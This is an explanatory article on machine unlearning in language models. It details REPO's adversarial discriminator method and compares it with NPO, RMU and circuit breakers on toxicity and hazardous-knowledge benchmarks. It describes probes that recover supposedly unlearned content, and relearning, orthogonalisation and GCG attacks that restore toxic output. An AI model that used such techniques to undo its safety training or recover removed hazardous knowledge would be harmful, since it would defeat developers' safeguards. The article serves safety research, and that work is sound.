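# Removing memorised data and unsafe skills from language models by making their representations indistinguishable

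## Removing a capability from a language model, and the question left open

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has particular data, knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. The field is young for language models, but *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) already covers more than 180 papers published since 2021. Data protection law gives some people a right to have their personal data erased, copyright holders object to models that reproduce their work, and developers worry about models that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining without the offending text would address most of these concerns, but retraining a large model for every request costs far too much.

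One family of unlearning methods trains a small classifier to tell unwanted text from acceptable text by a model's internal states, then changes the model until the classifier fails. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) give the main demonstration on language models, using their method, REPO, to reduce toxic language in three small models. It is an open question whether the same procedure would remove a memorised document, knowledge about pathogens or skill at breaking into computers.

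A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position, using the vectors at earlier positions as well. The vector at one position and one layer is a hidden state, or representation. At the top of the stack sits the output head, which turns the last hidden state $R$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

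$$V = WR + b, \qquad P(\text{next token} = i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are numbers set during training, and the second formula (the softmax) turns scores into probabilities. The model draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Everything the model writes therefore passes through that last hidden state, but a hidden state can also contain a lot of information that the head never turns into text.

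An unlearning task is defined by two sets of examples. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. These sets mark out some targets much more precisely than others. The boundary is exact in TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each (*Replay What Matters*, 2026), because the forget set is all the pairs for some of those authors. The boundary is much rougher for hazardous knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses papers and documents from fields such as biosecurity as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Most words in a virology paper are harmless, and Qiu and colleagues say the simplest methods often damage a model's general ability partly because they suppress these ordinary words along with the dangerous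 ones.

### Three aims under one name

Suppose a web page in the training data included a woman's home telephone number, and she asks the developer to remove the number from the model.

At a minimum, the developer can make the output unlikely, so that the model answers a request for her number with a refusal or a wrong number. The standard baseline is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set so that each step lowers the probability of those texts. A stricter developer would also make the number unreadable inside the model. Someone with a copy of the model could then feed in her name, train a probe (a small classifier that tests whether a property can be read from hidden states) and still fail to recover the digits.

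The third aim, which is the classical definition of unlearning, is to match a model that never saw the page. Such a model may well get her area code right, because it can infer the code from the town she lives in, but it would give her real number about the same tiny probability as any other local number. If a developer trains too hard against the number, the model gives it far less probability than other local numbers, and anyone who compares the probabilities can identify it.

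The first two aims can come apart completely, as Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities as they were. Now take a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states such that a unit step along it changes every score by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon$. Suppose some sensitive content $S$ shifts the hidden state along $v$ by an average amount $\mu_S$, on top of Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$, and affects it in no other way. Writing $C$ for the text so far and $Z$ for the next token, they show that

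$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

The quantity $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ spreads, and equals its variance when $\mu_S$ is Gaussian. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output carries no information about $S$ at all. If the spread is also 15 times the noise variance, the hidden state still carries at least two bits. (The second bound needs $S$ to vary continuously, as a numerical encoding of meaning does; for a short list of possible answers it drops to zero and guarantees nothing.)

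That proves a model *can* be in this condition, but leaves open whether real unlearning methods put models there. To find out, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe for each layer, a copy of the output head that reads that layer's hidden states, on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the other 20%. One held-out question was about the year a television presenter hosted a particular stag party, which was 2005. The model had been unlearned with NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), a common method that lowers the likelihood of forget texts relative to a frozen copy of the original model. It answered 2004, while the probe three layers below the top produced 2005. One question about a year is weak evidence, but the probes also recovered substantial stretches of news text from models whose own output reproduced almost none of it.

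A relearning test, which briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model to see how quickly the removed ability returns, supports the same conclusion. On news articles, NPO cut a score for word-for-word reproduction from 56.3 to 0.3, but 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set raised it to 41.5.

Testing the third aim requires a reference model, which researchers usually don't have. TOFU is designed to provide one. Its data describe fictional authors, so researchers teach them to a model by fine-tuning and can easily produce a second model that learned only the retain set. TOFU's "forget quality" is a statistical test of how closely the unlearned model's behaviour resembles the second model's. Without such a reference, a score can be hard to interpret. Reisizadeh and colleagues report a membership score, which is meant to detect whether a text was in the training data, and treat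 lower values as better. On TOFU, the original model scored −1.8 and the rival methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, while their own method scored −104.6. Their comparison includes no retrained model, and a drop that far beyond the others looks more like the hole around the telephone number than like a model that never saw the data.

### What success means for each target

Toxic language is a manner of writing, so removing it does not require the model to lose any facts. Removal succeeds if prompts that used to produce insults or abuse now produce equally fluent text on the same subject without them. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates the probability that people would perceive a text as toxic, and fluency with tests of how well the model still predicts Wikipedia text. The third aim barely applies here. They used the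 original model's behaviour on harmless text as the standard of comparison, since nobody had a copy of the same model trained without any toxic writing.

When the aim is to remove a memorised sequence, the target is a particular string. The usual definition, extractable memorisation, covers training text that a model reproduces when prompted in the right way, typically with the opening words. Removal succeeds if the model no longer produces the rest of the text from its opening or, by a stricter standard, if it continues the passage no better than a model that never saw it. The MUSE benchmark allows the stricter comparison because it includes retrained models. According to *BLADE* (2026), MUSE's news portion has 889 documents to forget and 1,777 to retain, and its books portion has 4 to forget and 12 to retain.

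MUSE scores a model's ability to reproduce a text word for word separately from its ability to answer questions about the content. The same NPO run that reduced word-for-word reproduction to 0.3 lowered the score for answering questions about the forgotten articles only from 63.7 to 41.3. That may be enough for a copyright complaint, but it would not help the woman with the telephone number if the model could still give her number in a sentence of its own.

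Hazardous knowledge consists of facts and procedures that could help someone cause serious harm, and no single string contains it. The usual measure is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so researchers treat about 25% accuracy, the score expected from guessing, as success, provided that the model keeps its score on a general test such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. This target is a substitute for the third aim. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adopts it because the relevant facts are scattered across web-scale training data, which makes retraining without them infeasible. The paper adds that a retrained model would probably score at least 25%. That seems right, because a model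 that knows ordinary biology can rule out some wrong answers.

A model can also get a low WMDP score by always picking option A or by being scrambled, since either way it scores near chance. Easley and Farquhar (2026) make both points in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, and call lower multiple-choice accuracy necessary but not sufficient for success. They also think general tests are too lenient a check on side effects. In their cybersecurity experiment, they instead tested harmless computing knowledge, which is closest to the target and so most at risk. They reasonably argue that few people would use a model that had become worse at all computing in order to lose the dangerous part.

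An unsafe skill is an ability to carry out harmful tasks. In computer security, that would mean finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it, rather than answering questions about how such attacks work. Removing the skill succeeds only if the model fails at these tasks but can still do ordinary programming. Deleting stored facts may not be enough, because a capable model might work them out again. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests this possibility with a harmless target. It first suppresses a model's recall of a named algorithm, then tests whether the model can work it out again by reasoning.

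### A general claim with one test behind it

Because of differences like these, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats dangerous knowledge and toxicity as separate targets and gives each its own training objective. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, by contrast, present their method as general, though they tested it only on toxicity, which they call a representative and urgent case. At the end of an appendix answering questions they expected from readers, they argue that the method could in principle remove any capability, such as memorised data or unsafe skills, because it "only requires a binary discriminator on hidden states" (a classifier that the model learns to defeat). They leave that generalisation to follow-up work. They do not define "unsafe skills", and they do not include hazardous knowledge among their examples, though their introduction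 names it as one of the problems that motivate the research.

The claim is correct about what the training needs in order to run, since anyone who can sort text into two labelled collections can train a discriminator on them. Whether defeating that discriminator removes the capability is a separate question. The toxicity experiments also used more than labels, because their data paired a non-toxic continuation with a toxic one for each prompt, which was built from a Wikipedia sentence. Both continuations were generated to match in topic and length, so that the discriminator would have little except toxicity to distinguish them by.

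It's not clear what the matching harmless text would be for a memorised page or a laboratory procedure. Easley and Farquhar had this difficulty with weapons knowledge. They found it easier to give an example of an unwanted answer than to specify how a model without that knowledge would have responded.

The follow-up work does not seem to have appeared yet. Differently worded searches of arXiv full texts and the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no later paper that cites REPO and tests it on another target. The searches did not include a citation index, so they could have missed such a paper. The abstract of *REPO* on the ICML 2026 site still covers only toxicity.

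Related methods exist for other targets. Reisizadeh and colleagues train a model against probes that try to reconstruct the forgotten text, whereas a REPO discriminator only has to label it. They tested their method on TOFU and on MUSE's news articles. Easley and Farquhar's method is closer to REPO, though developed independently. It trains a model against a classifier that separates forget from retain instructions by their hidden states, and they tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on TOFU. They tried gradient reversal, which REPO uses to train model and discriminator together, and found it worked less well than training the two in alternating phases. They suspect that TOFU may be a worst case for their approach because its forget set is an arbitrary selection of authors with no property in common, so the classifier can do little except memorise the particulars of each one.

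## How a discriminator is trained to erase a distinction

The adversarial part of REPO comes from work on a different problem. Suppose a company has thousands of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and wants to sort book reviews the same way but has no labels for them. A classifier trained on the film reviews will partly rely on words such as "soundtrack", which don't help with book reviews. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) proposed training the classifier on representations that contain as little information as possible about whether a review is of a film or a book.

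The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each review into a representation. A task head uses that representation to predict whether the review is positive, and a discriminator uses it to predict whether the review is about a film or a book. Each prediction has a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. Only the labelled film reviews contribute to the task head's loss, $L_y$. The discriminator's loss, $L_d$, doesn't depend on sentiment labels, so both kinds of review contribute to it.

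Training a neural network means computing the gradient of a loss (its slope with respect to each weight) and moving every weight a small step downhill. Here the task head moves downhill on $L_y$ and the discriminator downhill on $L_d$, but the feature extractor moves downhill on $L_y$ and uphill on $L_d$:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

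Here $\theta_f$ denotes the feature extractor's weights, $\mu$ the step size and $\lambda$ the weight on the discriminator's loss. If the sign in front of $\lambda$ were a plus, training would make films and books easier to tell apart.

Standard software adjusts every weight to reduce the loss, so Ganin and colleagues placed a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. They write this as $\mathcal{R}(x) = x$ and $d\mathcal{R}/dx = -I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. No function satisfies both equations, but software can run the layer because programmers define the forward and backward calculations separately.

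A bound on the error for book reviews gives the method theoretical support. It adds the error on film reviews, a distance between the two sets of representations, and terms for sample size and for how well a single classifier could do on both kinds of review. Ganin and colleagues estimate the distance as $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. A perfect classifier gives a distance of 2, and one that does no better than chance gives 0. The bound holds only if the discriminator can represent every rule that the task head can.

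Domain adaptation erases the distinction only as a means to better predictions, whereas in unlearning the erasure is the goal. *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to unlearning in image classifiers before REPO did so for text.

### REPO's two losses

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues start from triples of a prompt $x_p$, a benign continuation $x_r$ to retain and a toxic continuation $x_f$ to forget. Their dataset has 24,576 pairs. A language model wrote each benign continuation by choosing the most probable token at every step. The toxic ones came from PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which steers a model's writing, here with a toxicity probe. Joining the prompt to each continuation gives a retain sequence $s_r$, with label 0, and a forget sequence $s_f$, with label 1.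 The transformer layers serve as the feature extractor and the output head as the task head.

One loss preserves the model's behaviour on benign text. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original at every token of the retain sequence, prompt included:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|s_r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_r|} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^t_{\text{ref}}(s_r)\,\|\,\pi^t_\theta(s_r)\big)\right]$$

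Here $\pi^t(s_r)$ is the set of next-token probabilities after the first $t$ tokens, and $|s_r|$ is the number of tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. The anchor to the frozen copy preserves the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas ordinary training on the benign text would only raise the probability of the tokens that came next in that text.

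The other loss belongs to the discriminator. For each token, it takes the hidden state at the last transformer block and outputs $q_t$, the estimated probability that the state came from a forget sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \mathrm{BCE}\big(q_t(s), d(s)\big)\right]$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is $-\log q$ when the label $d$ is 1 and $-\log(1-q)$ when it is 0, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The discriminator maps the hidden state to 16 numbers and those to two scores, one per label. For GPT-2 small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, the discriminator has 12,338 weights, compared with roughly 124 million in the language model. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also tried a single-layer discriminator, which worked less well. Even the two-layer version can't represent every rule available to an output head that chooses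 among some 50,000 tokens, so the guarantee from domain adaptation doesn't apply.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) explains that an ideal discriminator's log-odds for a given state equal the logarithm of the ratio between the density of forget examples and the density of retain examples at that state, up to a constant that depends on the sizes of the two groups. If both groups have the same number of tokens, an output of 0.8 means that states like this one are four times as common in forget text as in retain text. The ideal discriminator outputs one half everywhere only if the two groups have the same distribution of states.

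That condition applies to the two groups as a whole. The loss handles one token's state at a time and has no term that compares a toxic continuation with the benign continuation of the same prompt. Pairing the continuations helps because it balances the groups for topic and length.

The full objective has one line for the language model and one for the discriminator:

$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}, \qquad \min_{\theta_d}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$$

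The weights $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ belong to the transformer layers, the output head and the discriminator. This is a minimax problem, because the model and the discriminator push $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$ in opposite directions. Without the anchor, the model could trivially succeed by giving every token the same hidden state, which would defeat any discriminator but make the model useless. Less extreme damage is also possible. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) points out that removing an attribute from a representation may also remove information that the main task needs.

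The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between erasure and the anchor. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used 0.2 for their two GPT-2 models and 0.5 for Gemma 2B. In the formula $\alpha$ is the weight on the anchor, but their appendix describes it as the weight on the adversarial loss. For GPT-2, erasure counted four times as much as the anchor if the formula is right, and a quarter as much if the appendix is. The formula seems more likely to be right, because their pseudocode matches it.

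### One training step

Each step of the algorithm goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of triples (128 for GPT-2 small, 16 for Gemma 2B) and join each prompt to both of its continuations.
2. Run the retain sequences through the model and the frozen copy, and compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$.
3. Run the retain and forget sequences through the model, pass the last block's states to the discriminator, and compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$.
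4. Update the discriminator: $\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \eta_d\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$.
5. Update the language model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\big(\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}\big)$.

The last step has a plus sign where the objective has a minus. The gradient reversal layer accounts for the difference. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$ starts at the discriminator's output and travels back through the discriminator with its usual sign, so the discriminator improves at its task. The gradient then crosses the reversal layer on its way into the transformer and changes sign there. Written out, the updates to the language model are

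$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\big(\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}\big), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \eta\,\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The discriminator reads the state before it reaches the output head, so the head receives no adversarial signal. Reading the state there also lets the method, in principle, remove information stored in a direction that the head ignores.

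At the first step, the model and the frozen copy are still identical, so the anchor's gradient is zero and the whole update comes from an untrained discriminator. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, which should keep these early, mostly arbitrary changes small.

The discriminator gets one update for each update of the language model. This takes little compute, but the discriminator may lag behind the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead base the penalty on probes at several layers that have already reached their best performance on the current model. Training the probes to that point takes more compute.

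### A worked example

Take one benign token and one toxic token, and suppose that a hidden state is a single number, 0 for the benign token and 2 for the toxic one. Let the discriminator be $q = \sigma(h-1)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The slope of the loss with respect to the state is then simply $q - d$. With a step size of 1, and leaving out the anchor and the weight $1-\alpha$, the numbers are:

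| | Benign token | Toxic token |
|---|---|---|
| State $h$ | 0 | 2 |
| Label $d$ | 0 | 1 |
| Discriminator's output $q$ | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Slope $q-d$ | 0.269 | −0.269 |
| State after an ordinary step | −0.269 | 2.269 |
| State after a reversed step | 0.269 | 1.731 |

An ordinary step moves the states apart and lowers the loss to 0.248, while the reversed step moves them together and raises it to 0.393. In real training, the states move because the model's weights change. The anchor also penalises changes to the next-token probabilities on benign text, which moving the benign state usually causes. No term directly penalises moving the toxic state, so it will probably move more than the benign one.

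When the two states meet at 1, the discriminator outputs one half for both and the loss is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The model could raise the loss further by moving the states past each other. With the benign token at 1.5 and the toxic one at 0.5, the same discriminator would be wrong about both and its loss would be 0.974, but the states would be distinguishable again, in the opposite order. Continued training of the discriminator prevents this, because it would soon reverse its rule. The method therefore depends on a discriminator that keeps up with changes in the model.

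A different problem is that an overconfident discriminator gives the model a weak training signal. With a steeper rule, $q = \sigma(5(h-1))$, the discriminator gives the toxic token a probability of 0.993, and the slope at that token shrinks to −0.033, about an eighth of what it was. The signal is weakest when the two kinds of text are easiest to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues mention this difficulty for very dissimilar domains and point to a known remedy, computing the model's gradient from a different loss function. The problem would probably matter more for virology papers and Wikipedia articles than for two continuations of the same sentence.

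### Which tokens carry the signal

A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The retain and forget sequences share the same prompt, so the model computes identical states for both until the prompt ends, and only the continuation tokens carry information about the label. The discriminator receives each prompt state twice, once with label 0 and once with label 1, so its best output is one half. The gradients from the two copies cancel at that output, as long as the sequences are equally long.

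With a 20-token prompt and 20-token continuations, a discriminator that classified every continuation token correctly but could only guess on the prompt tokens would be right 75% of the time overall, with an average loss of about 0.35. An accuracy of 75% would therefore mean that training had erased nothing.

It also has a less obvious consequence for the first word of the continuation. The model chooses that word from the state at the last prompt token, which is the same in both sequences. The discriminator gives no useful signal there, and the anchor, which covers the prompt, holds the probabilities at that position to those of the original model. So no part of the objective directly makes the model less likely to *begin* a toxic continuation. (The probability can still change as a side effect, because every position uses the same weights.)

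Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues argue informally that the objective should change what the model writes next. The output head's scores depend only on the final hidden state, so if the states along a toxic continuation match those along the benign one, the next-token probabilities match too. After writing a hostile word, the model would then continue as though it had written a harmless one.

This may well be enough for abuse that runs over several words, but it would not be enough for a question whose answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. If the forget and retain sequences shared the same question as a prompt and differed only in the answer, training would not push the model to erase anything from the state it uses to predict the letter. A developer would have to arrange the data differently, for example by contrasting dangerous questions with harmless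 ones.

### How other methods use the same text

Two of the methods that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compare with REPO work on output probabilities. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for training models on human preferences, uses the same kind of pairs. For each response, take its current probability divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the model, and call this ratio $r_w$ for the preferred response and $r_l$ for the dispreferred one. DPO minimises

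$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\log(r_w/r_l)\big)$$

This raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and the updates are larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method responds to departures from the frozen copy.

NPO modifies DPO by dropping the preferred response and keeping only the dispreferred one, which is the text to be forgotten. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to fix gradient ascent, which keeps updating the model at full strength after it has forgotten a text and soon reduces its output to gibberish. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its original probability. This factor starts at 1 and, with $\beta = 0.5$, falls to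 0.18 by the time the text is a hundred times less likely. Neither DPO nor NPO has a term for hidden states, so changing the output is enough to lower either loss, whatever the hidden states still contain.

RMU does act on hidden states. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\big\|h^{(l)}_\theta(x_F) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\big\|h^{(l)}_\theta(x_R) - h^{(l)}_{\text{frozen}}(x_R)\big\|^2$$

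where $x_F$ is forget text, $x_R$ is retain text, $h^{(l)}$ is the state at layer $l$, $u$ is a random direction fixed in advance, and $c$ sets how far along it the forget states should go. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) calls this destination a "content-independent target", since it has nothing to do with what the text says. Dang and colleagues found that training fails to converge when the forget states are longer vectors than $c$, which makes RMU less effective at middle and late layers.

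RMU and REPO are designed to produce nearly opposite results. When RMU succeeds, the states of forget text cluster around a point that ordinary text would rarely reach, so a discriminator could easily pick them out. REPO moves the states of forget text towards those of benign text. This is closer to the goal of matching a model that never saw the forget data, but only if such a model would treat the two kinds of text alike.

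In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train the model until its state on harmful text is at right angles to the original state on the same text, while keeping states on retain text close to where they were. They considered RMU's random direction and concluded that it was neither necessary nor the best choice. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes MLP Breaking, which applies the same right-angle idea to the outputs of one component within each layer. Both methods move the new state away from the original without specifying where it should end up.

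### What the method requires of a target

The objective places four demands on anything that a developer might want to remove.

1. There must be labelled text that contrasts. Someone has to sort text into forget and retain examples that differ in the target and in little else. The discriminator's loss will run on any two collections, which makes it more flexible than DPO: *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* had to leave DPO out of its WMDP comparison because the forget data there are plain documents. But if the collections also differ in style or topic, the discriminator can rely on those differences, and the model can defeat it by erasing them while the target survives.

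2. The difference must be readable at the chosen layer. If the discriminator can't separate the two kinds of text to begin with, its gradient contains nothing but noise. In the toxicity data this condition held almost by construction, since a probe had helped to steer the toxic text in the first place. It may fail if the text doesn't bring out the target inside the model. Zou and colleagues ran into this with models that refuse harmful requests, because a request followed by a harmful answer may not set off the processes that they wanted to disrupt. Their solution was to delete the requests and train on the harmful answers alone.

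3. The target must sit in particular tokens. REPO gives every token of a forget continuation the label 1, including "the" and "and", and then averages over all of them. If two tokens in a sequence of 200 carry the target, they supply 1% of that sequence's loss. An insult is usually easy to locate. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues averaged the states over short segments before passing them to the discriminator, the changes spread to neighbouring tokens and the results got worse. A plan for an attack could be harder, since it might consist of steps that each look harmless.

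4. The retain text must cover whatever should survive, because the anchor directly protects only the behaviour that the retain text brings out. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) shows how awkward this choice can be. Its authors collected retain texts on biology and computing specifically, but their method, a forerunner of RMU, worked better with general Wikipedia text, which was less likely to teach the model the forgotten material again. The choice is harder for REPO, which uses the same retain text as its anchor and as the destination for the forget states. With Wikipedia as the retain set, ordinary virology has little protection. With ordinary virology as the retain set, the protection is much better, but the discriminator has to find a far smaller difference. A developer could add extra text to the anchor alone, which the toxicity experiments did not try.

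## What the method did to toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built the dataset of 24,576 pairs, now called PairToxicity, for *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, which studies how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, published by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that also makes Perspective API. The probe's input was the model's last-layer hidden states averaged over a comment, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The prompts in the pairs were sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 wrote the toxic continuations using PPLM, guided by the probe.

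*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes PPLM, a method designed to work without retraining. Before each new token, PPLM computes which change to the model's stored internal states would raise the classifier's score, and takes a few small steps in that direction. The model then generates the token from the altered states. A penalty for departing from the model's ordinary predictions keeps the text fluent.

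Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used these pairs to train GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and the base version of Google's Gemma-2B, which has about two billion weights. None of the three had received instruction or safety training. The team updated every weight in the GPT-2 models, but for Gemma they trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA). They measured toxicity on PairToxicity and on 1,199 "challenge" prompts from the public collection RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they tend to draw extremely toxic text from language models. Perspective API scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

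### How far toxicity fell

On GPT-2 Small, the average score on the challenge prompts fell from 0.512 to 0.191. The paper's main comparison gives 0.21 instead of 0.191, still below the 0.24 for NPO, the next-best method. Scores for the larger models fell by similar amounts, from 0.513 to 0.206 for GPT-2 Medium and from 0.486 to 0.215 for Gemma-2B. On PairToxicity, GPT-2 Small's average score fell from 0.282 to 0.102 for the toxic examples and stayed at about 0.045 for the benign ones.

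The models' general ability hardly changed on any of three measures. GPT-2 Small's perplexity on WikiText-2 went from 28.0 to 28.2. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about real text, and a value of 28 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. F1, which measures how many words the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence shares with the real continuation, stayed at 0.193. Gemma-2B's score on MMLU went from 41.8% to 42.2%.

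These are fairly lenient tests of side effects. The training prompts also came from WikiText-2, so the anchor protected very similar text throughout training. MMLU is more independent, but it only requires a model to pick an answer from a list. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared five methods on it, and all of them stayed within a percentage point of the original model's score. They left the GPT-2 models out of this test because models that small score near chance.

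REPO also raised the model's perplexity on the toxic continuations themselves from 18.1 to 70.8, so a typical token in them became about a quarter as probable as before. RMU, which Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues adapted to toxicity for comparison, raised it to 2,080. The RMU-trained model's output on toxic prompts was largely unintelligible, roughly as one would expect from a method that pushes hidden states towards a random point.

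The circuit-breaker method of Zou and colleagues failed differently. On GPT-2 Medium it did almost as well as REPO on PairToxicity (0.120 against 0.116), but much of that improvement did not carry over to the challenge prompts, where it scored 0.332. On GPT-2 Small it had almost no effect on the challenge prompts, scoring 0.500 against the original model's 0.512. Both methods were new to this task, so better settings might have helped them.

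### How much came back

The relearning test fine-tuned each model on ten randomly chosen toxic examples, three times over, and then measured toxicity again. Methods that began with different reductions are easier to compare by the share of the lost toxicity that returned. For REPO on GPT-2 Medium, toxicity had fallen by 0.307 and relearning brought back 0.088, or 29%. The same calculation for the other methods, using the scores on the challenge prompts, gives:

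| Model and method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (originally 0.513) | | | |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 52% |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 67% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 191% |
| Gemma-2B (originally 0.486) | | | |
| REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 15% |
| DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 25% |
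| NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 47% |
| RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 172% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.412 | 0.402 | none |

A figure above 100% means the model ended up more toxic than before unlearning. NPO's 47% on Gemma-2B doesn't mean much, because NPO had removed so little toxicity.

The starting score for GPT-2 Medium is a little odd because it is almost identical to the score for GPT-2 Small, while Lee and colleagues reported 0.453 for GPT-2 Medium, also using Perspective API and the same number of challenge prompts. With their figure as the starting point, the shares would be about 36% for REPO and 58% for DPO, so the ranking is the same with either starting score.

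REPO had an advantage over DPO in these experiments, but its objective may not be the only cause. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained REPO at five times DPO's learning rate on both models, and on the GPT-2 models they checked, REPO moved the weights substantially further from the original. They cite earlier evidence that models whose weights move further are harder to return to their old behaviour. They attribute the larger movement to REPO's design. The learning rate probably also contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models trained with RMU at the same learning rate as REPO became toxic again far more easily. Comparing the methods after equal amounts of weight change would help to settle this.

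Fine-tuning on benign examples instead left REPO's toxicity practically unchanged, at 0.207 on GPT-2 Medium. (The paper's discussion of relearning quotes only results from this milder test, and labels some of them as results from the toxic examples.)

Another test, enhanced GCG, measures whether automatically optimised prompts can bring the toxicity back. On GPT-2 Medium, toxicity rose only from 0.206 to 0.208 with REPO, but from 0.224 to 0.660 with DPO. The gap was much smaller on Gemma-2B, where toxicity with DPO rose only from 0.244 to 0.269.

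REPO's least favourable result came from orthogonalisation, a test that deletes a chosen direction from the model's internal computations and measures how much toxicity returns. On GPT-2 Medium, toxicity rose from 0.206 to 0.308 with REPO and from 0.224 to 0.315 with DPO. REPO regained 33% of the toxicity it had removed and DPO regained 31%, so REPO was no more robust by this measure. Deleting a direction can't teach a model anything, so the increase suggests that some of the toxic behaviour had survived unlearning and that something along the deleted direction had been suppressing it. On Gemma-2B, the same test had almost no effect with either method.

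### Which parts of the method mattered

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues ran their numerical ablations, in which they changed one part of the method at a time, on GPT-2 Small. A single-layer discriminator, which can only draw a straight boundary between the two groups of hidden states, reduced toxicity on the challenge prompts to 0.240, compared with 0.191 for the two-layer version. It therefore achieved about 85% of the two-layer version's reduction. A straight boundary can capture most of what distinguishes toxic text in these models, which fits the high accuracy of the linear probe.

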